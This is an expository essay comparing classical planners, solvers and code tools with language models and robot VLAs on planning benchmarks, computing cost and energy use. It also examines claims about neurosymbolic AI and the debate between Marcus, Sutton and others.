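Unlike in ARC-AGI-3, where players have to discover the rules, in classical planning people write down every rule in advance. A program called a planner then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting situation to the goal. On these problems a symbolic program can do all of the reasoning, so it is easy to compare how much computing it and a language model use. A symbolic program can do less of a robot's work, because the robot also has to see and grasp things.

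### How a planner works

A planner represents each situation, or state, as a set of facts. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before it, and effects, which are the facts it adds and removes. In Blocksworld, a standard test problem, a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table using four actions. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Removes |
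|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x on table, x clear, hand empty | holding x | x on table, x clear, hand empty |
| Put down x | holding x | x on table, x clear, hand empty | holding x |
| Unstack x from y | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty |
| Stack x on y | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear |

A problem with three blocks looks like this:

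Start: C on A, A on table, B on table, C clear, B clear, hand empty

Goal: A on B, B on C

Only two actions are possible at the start: picking up B and unstacking C from A. The shortest plan has six steps: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. A program that pursued the two goals separately could easily waste effort. If it put A on B first, it would have to take A off before it could move B.

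The simplest planner tries every plan of one action, then every plan of two, and so on. There are 13 ways to arrange three blocks, 501 for five and about 59 million for ten. Practical planners therefore estimate how far each state is from the goal and explore first the states that seem nearest. A common way to estimate the distance is to assume that actions never make a true fact false, which makes the problem much easier to solve. Planners also need much less computation if they can return any valid plan instead of the shortest one.

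People usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file describes the possible facts and actions, and another gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. The same planner can then handle blocks, delivery trucks or lifts. Writing the rules takes far less labour than Cyc required. For example, four actions describe everything that can happen in Blocksworld.

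### PlanBench

Subbarao Khambhampati's group at Arizona State University built *PlanBench* (2022) to test whether language models can plan. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reported that neither of two versions of GPT-3 solved any problem with five blocks. Accuracy also dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the example plan in the prompt with a different one, which suggested that the model was mostly imitating the example.

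OpenAI's first reasoning models did much better. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave them 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and compared them with earlier language models and Fast Downward, a free classical planner. The researchers also used a "mystery" version, the same problems with different words for the actions and facts.

| System | Solved | Solved, mystery version | Seconds per problem | Cost per 100 problems |
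|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 0% | | $0.44 |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% | 10.8 | $3.69 |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 40.4 | $42.12 |
| Fast Downward | 100% | 100% | 0.27 | almost nothing |

Fast Downward ran on a personal computer and was still about 150 times faster than o1-preview, which ran on OpenAI's servers. A planner like Fast Downward treats names as arbitrary labels, so changing the words doesn't affect it. But o1-preview's score fell further, to 37.3%, when the group replaced the words with random strings.

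o1-preview also had difficulty with larger problems, solving 23.6% of 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks. When the goal was made impossible, o1-preview recognised this in 27% of cases and wrote out a full, necessarily wrong plan in 54%. A follow-up paper, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), found the same pattern in a delivery problem called Logistics. o1-preview solved 94% of the Logistics problems in an average of 84 seconds, but 52% when the words were random. Fast Downward solved all of them in 0.13 seconds each.

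Each correct plan cost about 43 cents with o1-preview and less than one cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The cheaper model gave many wrong answers, but a program can check a plan with almost no computation by carrying out its steps. The group had already reached 82% on part of the test by running a language model in a loop with such a checker.

### Where the models of 2026 stand

Newer models have caught up with planners in the number of problems they solve. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new problems of eight kinds, some with hundreds of blocks, for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025). They counted only plans that a checking program accepted. The models could not use tools, and each planner had 30 minutes per problem on a single processor core. They later added results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026.

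| System | Solved (of 360) | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini did best on problems with repetitive plans. It solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children, compared with 23 for Scorpion Maidu. But it solved only 16 of the 45 problems about planetary rovers, while LAMA solved 34. Classical planners are still well ahead when the plan has to be the shortest possible.

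Language models still cost far more to run than planners. Corrêa and colleagues say the models use orders of magnitude more energy, but give no measurements. Gemini's reasoning could use up to 65,536 tokens, which would cost roughly 66 cents at an assumed price of 10 dollars per million tokens. Running a planner for half an hour on one processor core would cost about 2.5 cents at an assumed 5 cents an hour, and planners solve many of the problems in seconds.

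The planners also have different strengths. The best planner scores for each kind of problem add up to 253, so running all three planners would solve more problems than Gemini, for at most 7.5 cents each. Running the planners first and passing only their failures to Gemini would solve at least 282 of the 360. Gemini would then work on at most 107 problems, though these would be harder and would probably need longer reasoning than average.

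Another comparison looks worse for planners. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro very large Blocksworld problems in which the goal blocks are scattered among many towers. The planner LAMA, with a limit of 60 seconds, failed beyond about 25 goal blocks, while Gemini solved some problems with more than 100.

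These problems have a simple solution, however: move the blocks above each goal block onto the table, then build the goal tower from the bottom up. Every block in the way must be moved, as must every goal block except the lowest, and each move takes two actions. If three goal blocks have 2, 0 and 1 blocks above them, the shortest plan has 2 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 10 actions. The Google DeepMind team used this formula to calculate the best possible result, and found signs in Gemini's reasoning that it followed the same procedure.

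LAMA had to search for a plan because it wasn't given the procedure. A programmer could write the procedure in a few lines of code, which would solve even the largest of these problems almost instantly. Gemini therefore outperformed general-purpose search, not symbolic methods in general. It was also less reliable than the paper's summary suggests. In the experiment with many goal blocks, Gemini solved about 58% of the problems, and only 21% with the shortest plan, whereas the summary describes near-perfect optimality.

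### The Tower of Hanoi and the effect of code

A better-known dispute concerned the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

In June 2025, Apple researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models could solve small versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle but failed completely at around ten disks or earlier. As the models approached that point, they wrote less reasoning. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning had a fundamental limit.

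Critics objected that the models had to write out every move. At ten tokens per move, fifteen disks would take about 330,000 tokens, more than the models could produce. In a published reply, Alex Lawsen reported that in preliminary tests, several models did well on large versions of the puzzle when he asked for a program that generates the moves. He also pointed out that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

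The length limit cannot explain the failures at ten disks, because that solution needs only about 10,000 tokens. But a model that knows the method can still make a mistake somewhere in a long list of moves. If each move is right 99.9% of the time, the chance of getting all 1,023 right is 36%. The experiment was therefore good evidence that models make mistakes in long calculations, and weaker evidence that they don't understand the puzzle.

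More important for computing costs, a program that solves the puzzle can be very short. To move n disks, it moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 smaller ones on top of it, using the same procedure for each smaller stack. A model can write this program in roughly 100 tokens, about a hundredth of the number it needs to list the moves for ten disks. Each added disk doubles the length of the list but doesn't lengthen the program.

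*PEA* (2025) measured the effect of code on 500 Blocksworld problems that required the plan with the lowest total action cost. When o1-mini reasoned in ordinary language, it solved 185. When it wrote a program that tried action sequences in order of cost, it solved all 500. The larger o1 improved from 452 to 500, so the two models did equally well with code. Exhaustive search works here because the problems in PlanBench have at most five blocks. With many more, the model would have to write a more efficient program or call a planner.

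### A robot that plays the Tower of Hanoi

Robots raise a different problem because they must recognise and grip blocks, which rules about blocks don't cover. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared such a model with a hybrid of a symbolic planner and small neural networks. In the comparison, a simulated robot arm played the Tower of Hanoi with blocks instead of disks.

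The VLA was π0, an openly available model whose main part has about 2 billion parameters. Duggan and colleagues trained it further on 300 recorded episodes, half of them complete games. They tested it both with only the instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi" and with a planner that gave it the correct next step each time.

| | VLA alone | VLA with correct plan | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 40 hours | 40 hours | 34 minutes |
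| Training energy | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |
| Success, single move | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Success, three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Success, four blocks (not in training) | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Energy per three-block game | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ | 0.83 kJ |

The hybrid learned from 50 recordings of a robot moving a single block, none of which showed a complete game. People labelled the transitions between situations in the recordings, and a solver used the labels to work out the preconditions and effects of each action, so nobody had to write the rules by hand. When the robot played, the user supplied the start and the goal, and a classical planner chose the moves. One small network located the blocks, and others controlled the arm.

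Duggan and colleagues report 50 trials per task, but this cannot be right for every figure, since 95% of 50 is not a whole number. The uncertainty hardly matters for the main result, because a score of 34% over 50 trials would have a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 48%, still far below the hybrid's score.

It is less clear that the planner caused the difference. A three-block game takes seven moves. If the VLA gets each move right 87% of the time, it should finish 0.87^7, or 38%, of its games, which is close to the 34% it achieved. At 99% per move, the hybrid should finish 93%, and it finished 95%. So most of the gap on three blocks comes from how reliably each system moves a block. The VLA didn't win a single game even when it was given the correct plan, which supports this explanation.

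Planning mattered more in the four-block puzzle, which takes 15 moves. With an 87% success rate per move, the VLA should still have won about 12% of its games, but it began with the first move of the three-block solution, which is wrong for four. The hybrid's planner worked out a new plan for four blocks.

The experiment also changed two things at once, because the hybrid adds a planner and replaces the large general model with small networks built for a few coloured blocks. Small networks need less energy with or without a planner, as the specialised low-compute networks for ARC puzzles showed. Duggan and colleagues did not test small networks without a planner, so the experiment can't show how much of the energy saving came from symbolic reasoning.

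The VLA may also have had a disadvantage in training. By default, the official training software converted recorded movements into relative ones, and Duggan and colleagues left this setting on even though their recordings were already relative. They report that turning it off did not qualitatively change the results.

### The claim of 100 times less energy

Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* says the approach could lead to AI systems that use 100 times less energy than current ones, but the experiment measured only one robot model on one puzzle. The article opens with the electricity consumption of data centres, which may lead readers to apply the figure to AI in general.

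The figure of 100 is also rounded up from 81 and covers only training, where the hybrid used 1.2% as much energy as the VLA. Tufts University says the hybrid used 5% as much energy when running, but the paper's figures give 7.5% for single moves and 10% for three-block games. The share falls to about 4% per completed game because the VLA failed so often.

For a robot in regular use, the energy for playing matters more than the energy for training. The VLA would use as much energy in about 8,600 games as it did in training. Over 100,000 games, the hybrid would use about a tenth as much energy as the VLA, including training. Training the VLA took only 19 kilowatt-hours, or about 3 dollars of electricity at an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a few minutes of an engineer's time labelling recordings could cost more than the electricity saved.

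The result does not apply to chatbots, because nobody can write down a start, a goal and a short list of actions for most of the questions people ask them. In their paper at the robotics conference ICRA, Duggan and colleagues were more cautious than the press release, recommending hybrids for work with explicit procedures, such as industrial assembly.

### Robots outside the puzzle

Most tasks require less planning. *SkipVLA* (Agrawal, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) keeps the large VLA but uses it less often. A motion planner, which calculates a path that avoids collisions, moves the robot through empty space, and the VLA takes over for grasping and placing. This planner works with geometry and doesn't reason about facts and goals, so it is symbolic only in the broad sense that it follows explicit procedures.

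The team tested SkipVLA on a real robot arm with two VLAs, in 20 trials per task. The table shows the average energy, in joules, that the robot's onboard computer used in successful trials.

| Task | π0.5 | π0.5 with SkipVLA | MolmoAct2 | MolmoAct2 with SkipVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one block in a box | 835 | 578 (−31%) | 1,877 | 712 (−62%) |
| Put two blocks in a box | 1,727 | 1,051 (−39%) | 3,237 | 1,562 (−52%) |
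| Stack three blocks | 1,976 | 1,631 (−17%) | 3,830 | 2,167 (−43%) |

Across the three tasks, energy use fell by an average of 29.1% for π0.5 and 52.4% for MolmoAct2, while success rates stayed the same or improved. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the planner helps by bringing the arm to a familiar position before each grasp, which keeps small errors from building up.

With both models, savings were smallest for stacking, where more of the work is careful placement. With π0.5, SkipVLA ran the VLA a third fewer times when putting one block in a box, but only 19% fewer times when stacking. Energy use fell by nearly the same proportions. The method is also limited to picking things up and putting them down, because it uses the gripper's opening or closing to determine when to switch.

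Household tasks offer more scope for rules about actions. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tests a hybrid in two simulated homes, on tasks such as heating an object and then putting it away. A vision-language model first explores the rooms and records facts, such as "the apple is in the fridge". It then writes a plan, while a program blocks every word that would lead to an impossible action. A tree search like AlphaZero's compares possible continuations of the plan.

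With a 4-billion-parameter model, the hybrid completed 94.5% of the tasks in one simulator and 90.3% in the other. A 27-billion-parameter model that chose its actions directly from the images completed 62.5% and 26.9%. In the harder simulator, the hybrid needed both the rules and the search. Its 27-billion-parameter version scored 95.5% with both, 32.3% without the search and 29.2% without the rules.

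The hybrid generated up to four times fewer tokens than the same model reasoning at length, and processed up to about 5.5 times fewer images than a model acting directly. Albinhassan and colleagues did not measure energy, and token counts exclude the computation used by the tree search, which could take up to 250 seconds per task. People supplied the rules for every action. A program took each goal from the benchmark's formal description, whereas a household robot would have to work out the goal from what its owner said.

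Symbolic structure can also improve results without saving computation. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a simple grammar to split each instruction into steps and gave the VLA one step at a time. The success rate rose from 71.2% to 76.5% on a set of simulated tasks and from 40% to 60% on a real robot, but the VLA still had to compute every movement.

### Why the savings shrink

Amdahl's law is part of the explanation, since a planner can save only the computation it replaces. In the Tower of Hanoi, rules determine every move. When a robot stacks blocks, much of the effort goes into contact and precise placement, which people find hard to describe in rules.

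Duggan's hybrid didn't need a large model because it only had to recognise and grip a few coloured blocks. A household robot may encounter thousands of kinds of objects, so it needs a large, general vision model even if its planner takes almost no computation. The planner can reduce how often the large model runs, as SkipVLA does, but can't eliminate the need for it.

A planner also depends on the facts that the network gives it. In the household tests, most of the hybrid's remaining failures happened before planning began. The vision model sometimes missed a small object, such as a fork that blended into the table, so no plan could include it. More detailed rules would not have helped. A closer look or a better vision model might have, but both require more neural computation.

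## Language models combined with rules, solvers and programs

In *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws*, Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) expect hybrids to save computation on far more than planning and puzzles. They argue that symbolic knowledge can reduce the data, parameters and energy that AI models need. Their main evidence is hybrids for common sense, text editing and off-road driving that each outperformed a larger neural network.

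### The argument against scaling

Velasquez and colleagues note that training Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated 191 million dollars, more than almost anyone outside the large companies can afford. They compare the growth of AI models with Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, while a fall in the power each transistor needed kept chips affordable to run for decades. They write that AI has no such counterbalance and that symbolic methods could provide one. But better neural methods already provide one, by reducing the compute needed for a given result roughly threefold a year.

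According to the article, neural networks learn easily where small changes in the input lead to small changes in the answer, but need more data and more parameters where the answer changes sharply. The proposed hybrid would translate what the network has learned into symbols whenever it reached a region of sharp change, reason with the symbols, and translate the result back into weights. Small networks would then be enough for the other regions. None of the article's examples goes through this whole cycle, so the case for the hybrid depends on how well the article's figures from narrower systems apply to it.

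### A common-sense model 100 times smaller than GPT-3

In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2 XL, a small network with about 1.5 billion parameters, to complete statements about everyday events. Given "X starts running, so X", it might add "gets in shape". The statements covered seven relations, such as a person's intentions, the effects of an action and what might prevent it. GPT-3 wrote 6.5 million of these statements for the training. The group also used 10,000 human judgements to build a critic, a classifier that removes doubtful statements. People then rated each model's completions.

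| Model | Training for this task | Completions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 45.1% |
| GPT-3 | A few examples in the prompt | 73.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | Statements written by GPT-3 | 78.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | Statements written by people | 81.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-3's statements, strictly filtered | 87.5% |

The small network also beat GPT-3 after learning from statements written by people, so its ability to beat a larger model came mostly from specialising in one task. GPT-3 came in several sizes, and the group used a smaller one, Curie, to write the completions in the training data because the 175-billion-parameter version was too expensive. The group says it tested GPT-3 by the same method, so the GPT-3 model it tested may have been much less than 100 times larger than the small network.

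"Symbolic" here means that the knowledge passes from one model to the other as statements people can read. No program reasons with these statements, and the finished model is an ordinary neural network. The best version also could not have been made without GPT-3. Velasquez and colleagues acknowledge that distillation requires an existing large model, but hope that symbolic knowledge will eventually make training large models unnecessary.

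The study is better evidence on whether language models can write down knowledge cheaply, a question that Cyc raised. GPT-3's statements cost about a tenth of a cent each, compared with about 6 cents for human-written ones and 7 dollars for an assertion in Cyc. Cyc's assertions are in formal logic, which is harder to write than short English phrases. Strict filtering raised the share of GPT-3's statements that people accepted from 78.5% to 96.4%, above the 86.8% for the human-written collection. Long arguments would still need a much lower error rate, about one in a thousand.

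### Ctrl-G against GPT-4

Ctrl-G makes a language model obey exact requirements, such as including a certain phrase or staying within a word limit. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*. The simplest way to enforce such a rule is to block every word that would make it impossible to satisfy. But if a sentence must end with "in the park", almost any beginning is still possible, so the model may write something unrelated and then attach the phrase. Ctrl-G instead estimates, for each candidate word, how likely the text is to satisfy the rule later:

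P(word | rule) ∝ P(word) × P(rule satisfied later | word)

Suppose the language model gives "sat" a probability of 0.6 and "walked" 0.4, and the chance of satisfying the rule is 0.1 after "sat" and 0.3 after "walked". Multiplying the two gives 0.06 for "sat" and 0.12 for "walked", so Ctrl-G chooses "walked" two thirds of the time. Calculating the chance of satisfying the rule exactly for a language model would mean considering every possible continuation. Ctrl-G therefore uses a hidden Markov model, a simpler statistical model of text for which this chance can be calculated exactly and quickly. Zhang and colleagues trained one with 2 billion parameters on 5 million texts generated by their 7-billion-parameter language model.

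They tested the pair on 800 story passages. For some passages, the added text had to include up to three given phrases, stay within a length range of at most 32 words, or both. The others had no such requirement. When there were requirements, Ctrl-G produced a satisfactory continuation 92% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-4. For text inserted between two given passages, the figures were 79% and 24%. GPT-4's continuations were rated higher for quality, averaging 4.40 out of 5 against 4.08 for Ctrl-G.

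A much simpler program could probably have closed most of this gap. Each system generated 128 versions of every answer, and GPT-4's entry was the version with the highest probability, whether or not it met the requirements. A program could instead have checked each version for the required phrase and word count, which takes almost no computation. If each version independently had only a 5% chance of meeting the requirements, at least one of the 128 would do so 99.9% of the time. The study shows that exact rules help with exact requirements, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 needed Ctrl-G's method.

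Ctrl-G's guidance also takes computation. The work per token grows with the size of the rule and the square of the number of hidden states, and Ctrl-G used 32,768 hidden states. For a rule with 900 transitions, that is about 10^12 operations per token, ignoring constant factors, compared with 1.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token for the language model. If Ctrl-G did this work once and reused it for all 128 versions, the guidance would add roughly half as much computation as the language model uses.

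Ctrl-G used a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 and did not need a model the size of GPT-4. Meta had already trained that Llama 2 model on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, a seventh of Chinchilla's training compute. Ctrl-G's symbolic part did not reduce the compute used for this training.

### A driving model with built-in physics

Unlike the common-sense model, the driving example required no large model at any stage. PhysORD, by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), predicts how an all-terrain vehicle will move over ground such as gravel or dense vegetation. It uses equations of mechanics to calculate the vehicle's next position and speed from the current ones and the forces on the vehicle. Two small networks estimate the quantities that are hard to calculate, mainly the forces between the vehicle and the ground. Because the equations already describe how a force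 changes the vehicle's motion, the networks don't have to learn this from data.

Zhao and colleagues report that PhysORD was 46.7% more accurate than purely neural methods, with 3.1% as many parameters. Velasquez and colleagues write that it could match the previous best with 0.1% of the training time and 1% of the data. Later in their article, they cite it for outperforming models "one hundred times their size", although the 3.1% figure means the other models were about 32 times larger.

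These are large relative savings on a very small amount of computation. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, PhysORD's networks have about 5,700 parameters, so the model it beat had roughly 180,000. That is about a millionth as many as GPT-3. The method also depends on equations that describe the problem well. Engineers have such equations for moving vehicles, but nobody has them for what makes a legal argument persuasive or a diagnosis correct.

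*To 'democratize' AI, make it work more like a human brain*, CU Boulder's announcement of the article by Velasquez and colleagues, says the approach could shrink the size and cost of AI platforms "thousands of times over". The largest reduction in the article is the thousandfold cut in training time for this driving model.

### The comparison with the brain

Velasquez and colleagues also point out that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 3.15 megawatt-hours over 18 years. Training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, about 400 times as much. They conclude that the brain learns far more efficiently.

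The comparison with the brain is weak evidence about whether symbolic methods would save energy. The brain is a network of neurons, and psychologists disagree about how it handles symbolic reasoning. Its low energy use seems to come from using very little energy per operation. Cotra estimates that a brain performs more computation while growing up than GPT-3's training required. A more brain-like chip might therefore save more energy than a more symbolic program.

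The two figures also cover different things. The brain's 3.15 megawatt-hours exclude the energy used by the rest of the body, in years of teaching and in the evolution that shaped the brain before birth. A brain's training benefits one person, whereas a company can copy a trained model for many people to use. Divided among a million users, GPT-3's training energy would come to 1.3 kilowatt-hours each, which a brain uses in less than three days.

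### Programs and solvers as tools

Language models now use symbolic methods mostly by calling them as tools. The model writes a program, an interpreter runs it, and the model continues from the result. Suppose a user borrows 10,000 dollars at 0.5% interest a month, repays 200 dollars a month, and asks how many payments it will take to clear the debt. A model reasoning in text can work through the months one by one. The debt is 9,850.00 dollars after the first payment, 9,699.25 after the second and 9,547.75 after the third, and the 58th payment clears it.

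At 25 tokens per month, this calculation takes 1,450 tokens. If each month's line is right 99.9% of the time, the whole calculation is right about 94% of the time. At 99% per line, the figure falls to 56%.

With an interpreter, the model only has to write a loop, perhaps 60 tokens long, that multiplies the debt by 1.005, subtracts 200 and counts the payments until the debt is cleared. For a model with 50 billion active parameters, this cuts the computation from 1.45 × 10^14 to 6 × 10^12 FLOP, a 24-fold reduction. The interpreter does 116 arithmetic operations, not counting its own overhead, and does them without mistakes. But the model still has to read the question and explain the answer, so if the calculation accounts for half the tokens, the overall reduction is only 1.9-fold. The program can also be wrong without triggering an error message, for example if it subtracts the payment before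 adding the interest.

An interpreter carries out steps that the model has chosen, whereas a solver searches for the answer itself. For example, a workshop might want to divide 20 jobs between two machines so that all the work finishes as early as possible. There are about a million ways to do it. A language model reasoning in text would probably use a rule of thumb, such as giving the next-longest job to whichever machine has less work. With jobs of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 hours, this rule produces a schedule that takes 7 hours, but putting the two long jobs on one machine and the three short ones on the other takes 6. A model with a solver only needs to write down the jobs and the goal, and the solver can guarantee the best schedule.

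Belle and Marcus (2026) describe several systems that combine language models with symbolic tools in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. In Logic-LM, a language model translates a question into logical formulas and a symbolic program solves them. ChatGPT's connection to WolframAlpha lets it look up facts such as the distance from Chicago to Tokyo.

In 2022, Gao, Madaan and colleagues ran one of the clearest controlled tests of combining a language model with programs. They had OpenAI's Codex model answer school mathematics problems either in text or by writing Python, a method they called PAL. Python raised accuracy from 65.6% to 72.0%. When they replaced the numbers in the problems with much larger ones and kept the wording the same, accuracy fell to 23.1% in text but only to 61.2% with Python, so most of the extra failures in text came from arithmetic.

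Tools also helped early reasoning models. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that access to Python raised o3's score on that year's AIME from 88.9% to 98.4%, and o4-mini's from 92.7% to 99.5%.

Researchers have measured accuracy much more often than tokens saved. The closest cost comparison is between Berman's and Pang's ARC systems. Writing Python was much cheaper, but the systems also differed in other ways. The loan example suggests that savings can be large for long calculations, but there is too little evidence to estimate the savings across everything people ask of a model.

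Structured reasoning can also reduce the training data a system needs. Jiayuan Mao, who developed the image-question system NSCL, told Nature that a purely neural network needs 700,000 examples to answer questions about simple scenes with 99% accuracy (reprinted in Scientific American as *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*). She said her hybrid needs a tenth as many, and still reaches 92% with 1% as many. The scenes contain only a few kinds of objects and relations, so a short list of symbolic operations is enough.

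### AlphaEvolve and the cost of machine learning

A hybrid can also reduce the computation that neural networks need by improving the software that trains and runs them. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, combines language models with an evolutionary search over programs. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates. The language models then propose changes to the code. AlphaEvolve compiles, runs and scores each version, and returns the best correct ones to a database from which it draws later examples. It also keeps some variety in the database, because a program that scores slightly worse now may lead to a better one later.

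AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, was published in *Nature* in January 2024. It evolved single short functions, and its results included a better way of packing items into containers and a new construction for a problem in combinatorics. FunSearch needed on the order of a million samples from its language model. AlphaEvolve can change whole files of code and, according to Google DeepMind, needs only thousands of samples from stronger models.

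Google reported three savings from AlphaEvolve when it announced the system.

| What AlphaEvolve improved | Saving Google reported |
|---|---|
| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres | 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources recovered |
| A matrix-multiplication routine used to train Gemini | Routine 23% faster, training time down 1% |
| FlashAttention, a routine used in transformers | Up to 32.5% faster |

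The data-centre rule deals with machines that have run out of memory but still have idle processors, or the reverse. AlphaEvolve found a short formula that rates how well a job fits the resources a machine has left. The formula is ordinary code, so engineers could read it before using it, and it takes almost no computation to run.

The second row is an example of Amdahl's law. If making a routine 23% faster shortens training by only 1%, that routine accounts for about 5% of training time. For a training run at Grok 4's estimated cost of 700 million dollars, a 1% saving is worth 7 million. But it contributes little to progress, since compute growing fivefold a year grows by 1% in slightly over two days. Matching the recent threefold yearly gain from better methods would take about a hundred such improvements a year, each adding to the others. Google didn't report how much computation AlphaEvolve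 used to find these improvements, though a saving across all its data centres would probably exceed the computation used in even a large search.

Other groups have had similar results. Deng and Li (2025), in *How large language models need symbolism*, report that NVIDIA engineers used a language model and a verifier to write a routine for transformers that ran faster than versions tuned by experts. Deng and Li also describe AutoSAT, in which a language model improves the rules inside a solver, so language models can make symbolic methods faster too. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems, and reports a good balance of quality and cost with open-weight models. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists further uses in mathematics, including new limits on how closely fast programs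 can approximate the shortest route through a set of cities.

AlphaEvolve works only where a program can score candidates automatically, and it works best where scoring is quick. Timing a routine takes seconds, but testing a new training recipe means training a model. Testing a thousand recipes, each with a thousandth of the compute of a full run, would use as much compute as the full run. AlphaEvolve can therefore speed up the code for an existing method more easily than it can find a better method, and better methods have provided most of the past gains in efficiency.

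People also have to define the goal, which can take longer than the search. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. As the search progressed, they discovered requirements they had not thought to state. Writing exact statements for Lean raises the same difficulty.

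### Who can claim the credit

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and Lenat's co-author on Cyc, has argued for hybrids for decades. He wrote in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) that larger models might already be approaching diminishing returns, and cited a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack, where a purely symbolic program beat the best neural entry by about three to one. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024), he predicted that generative AI "will soon flame out", though not disappear. More than two years later, demand for these models exceeds what the available chips can serve, so the forecast has failed at least commercially.

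Marcus interprets this success differently, arguing in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that the leading models improved by adopting the symbolic tools he had recommended. In a later post on X, he referred to "The biggest advance in AI since the LLM", his newsletter about Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and denied that he saw the companies' use of such tools as a failure.

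Whether this vindicates Marcus depends partly on how symbol manipulation is defined. The Nautilus essay defines it as representing information with symbols and processing them with something like algebra, logic or a computer program. A language model that runs Python clearly fits this definition. Belle and Marcus also count code interpreters as neurosymbolic, but in a footnote they leave open whether an interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver. They even consider AlphaFold, DeepMind's neural network for predicting protein structure, close in spirit to neurosymbolic systems because its design includes geometric constraints. Under such a broad definition, nearly every AI agent of 2026 is a hybrid, so the success of agents cannot show whether hand-written rules are useful.

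Sutton told Nature that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". He objects to the manual part, as he did in "The Bitter Lesson". A program that a model writes for itself and then discards contains no rules that people supplied for the task, so Sutton could accept this kind of tool use without giving up his argument. Marcus could also cite it as evidence for his own.

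LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning, according to Scientific American. The difficulty is probably that training improves a network through many tiny adjustments, and a rule that is either satisfied or broken doesn't show which adjustment would help. This is a serious problem for the cycle that Velasquez and colleagues propose, in which symbols would guide training. It matters less for tools, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to use an interpreter based only on whether the final answer was right.

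The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling considers the argument a distraction and says she will use anything that makes her robots better. But the positions lead to different predictions. If neural networks have a lasting weakness in reasoning, as Marcus believes, then turning off a model's tools should still greatly reduce its accuracy as models improve. If the weakness is temporary, the loss should shrink. The results in planning and Olympiad mathematics favour the second view, since models without tools now solve problems that earlier ones could not. An interpreter may still be worth using because it needs less computation, even for problems a model can solve without it.

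Another difference is who writes the symbolic part. Belle and Marcus think reliable answers require explicit models of the world, partly based on expert knowledge. Sutton's argument implies that a general model with a plain interpreter will overtake systems built on such knowledge. The programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote for itself in ARC-AGI-3 fit Sutton's expectation, but the success of hand-built engines in plane geometry doesn't. Deng and Li make the more modest claim that symbols designed by people are most useful where data are scarce, and PhysORD supports this.

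The most important disagreement for the cost of AI is whether symbolic knowledge can replace training compute. Velasquez and colleagues expect small models with such knowledge to do the work of large ones. So far, the companies that have given their models interpreters and search tools have kept increasing their spending on compute. They may be using the compute they save to attempt harder tasks, so this doesn't refute the idea. A direct test would be to train two general models to the same level on a broad set of tasks, one with symbolic knowledge built into its training and one without, and compare the total compute and human labour. None of the studies that Velasquez and colleagues cite does this.
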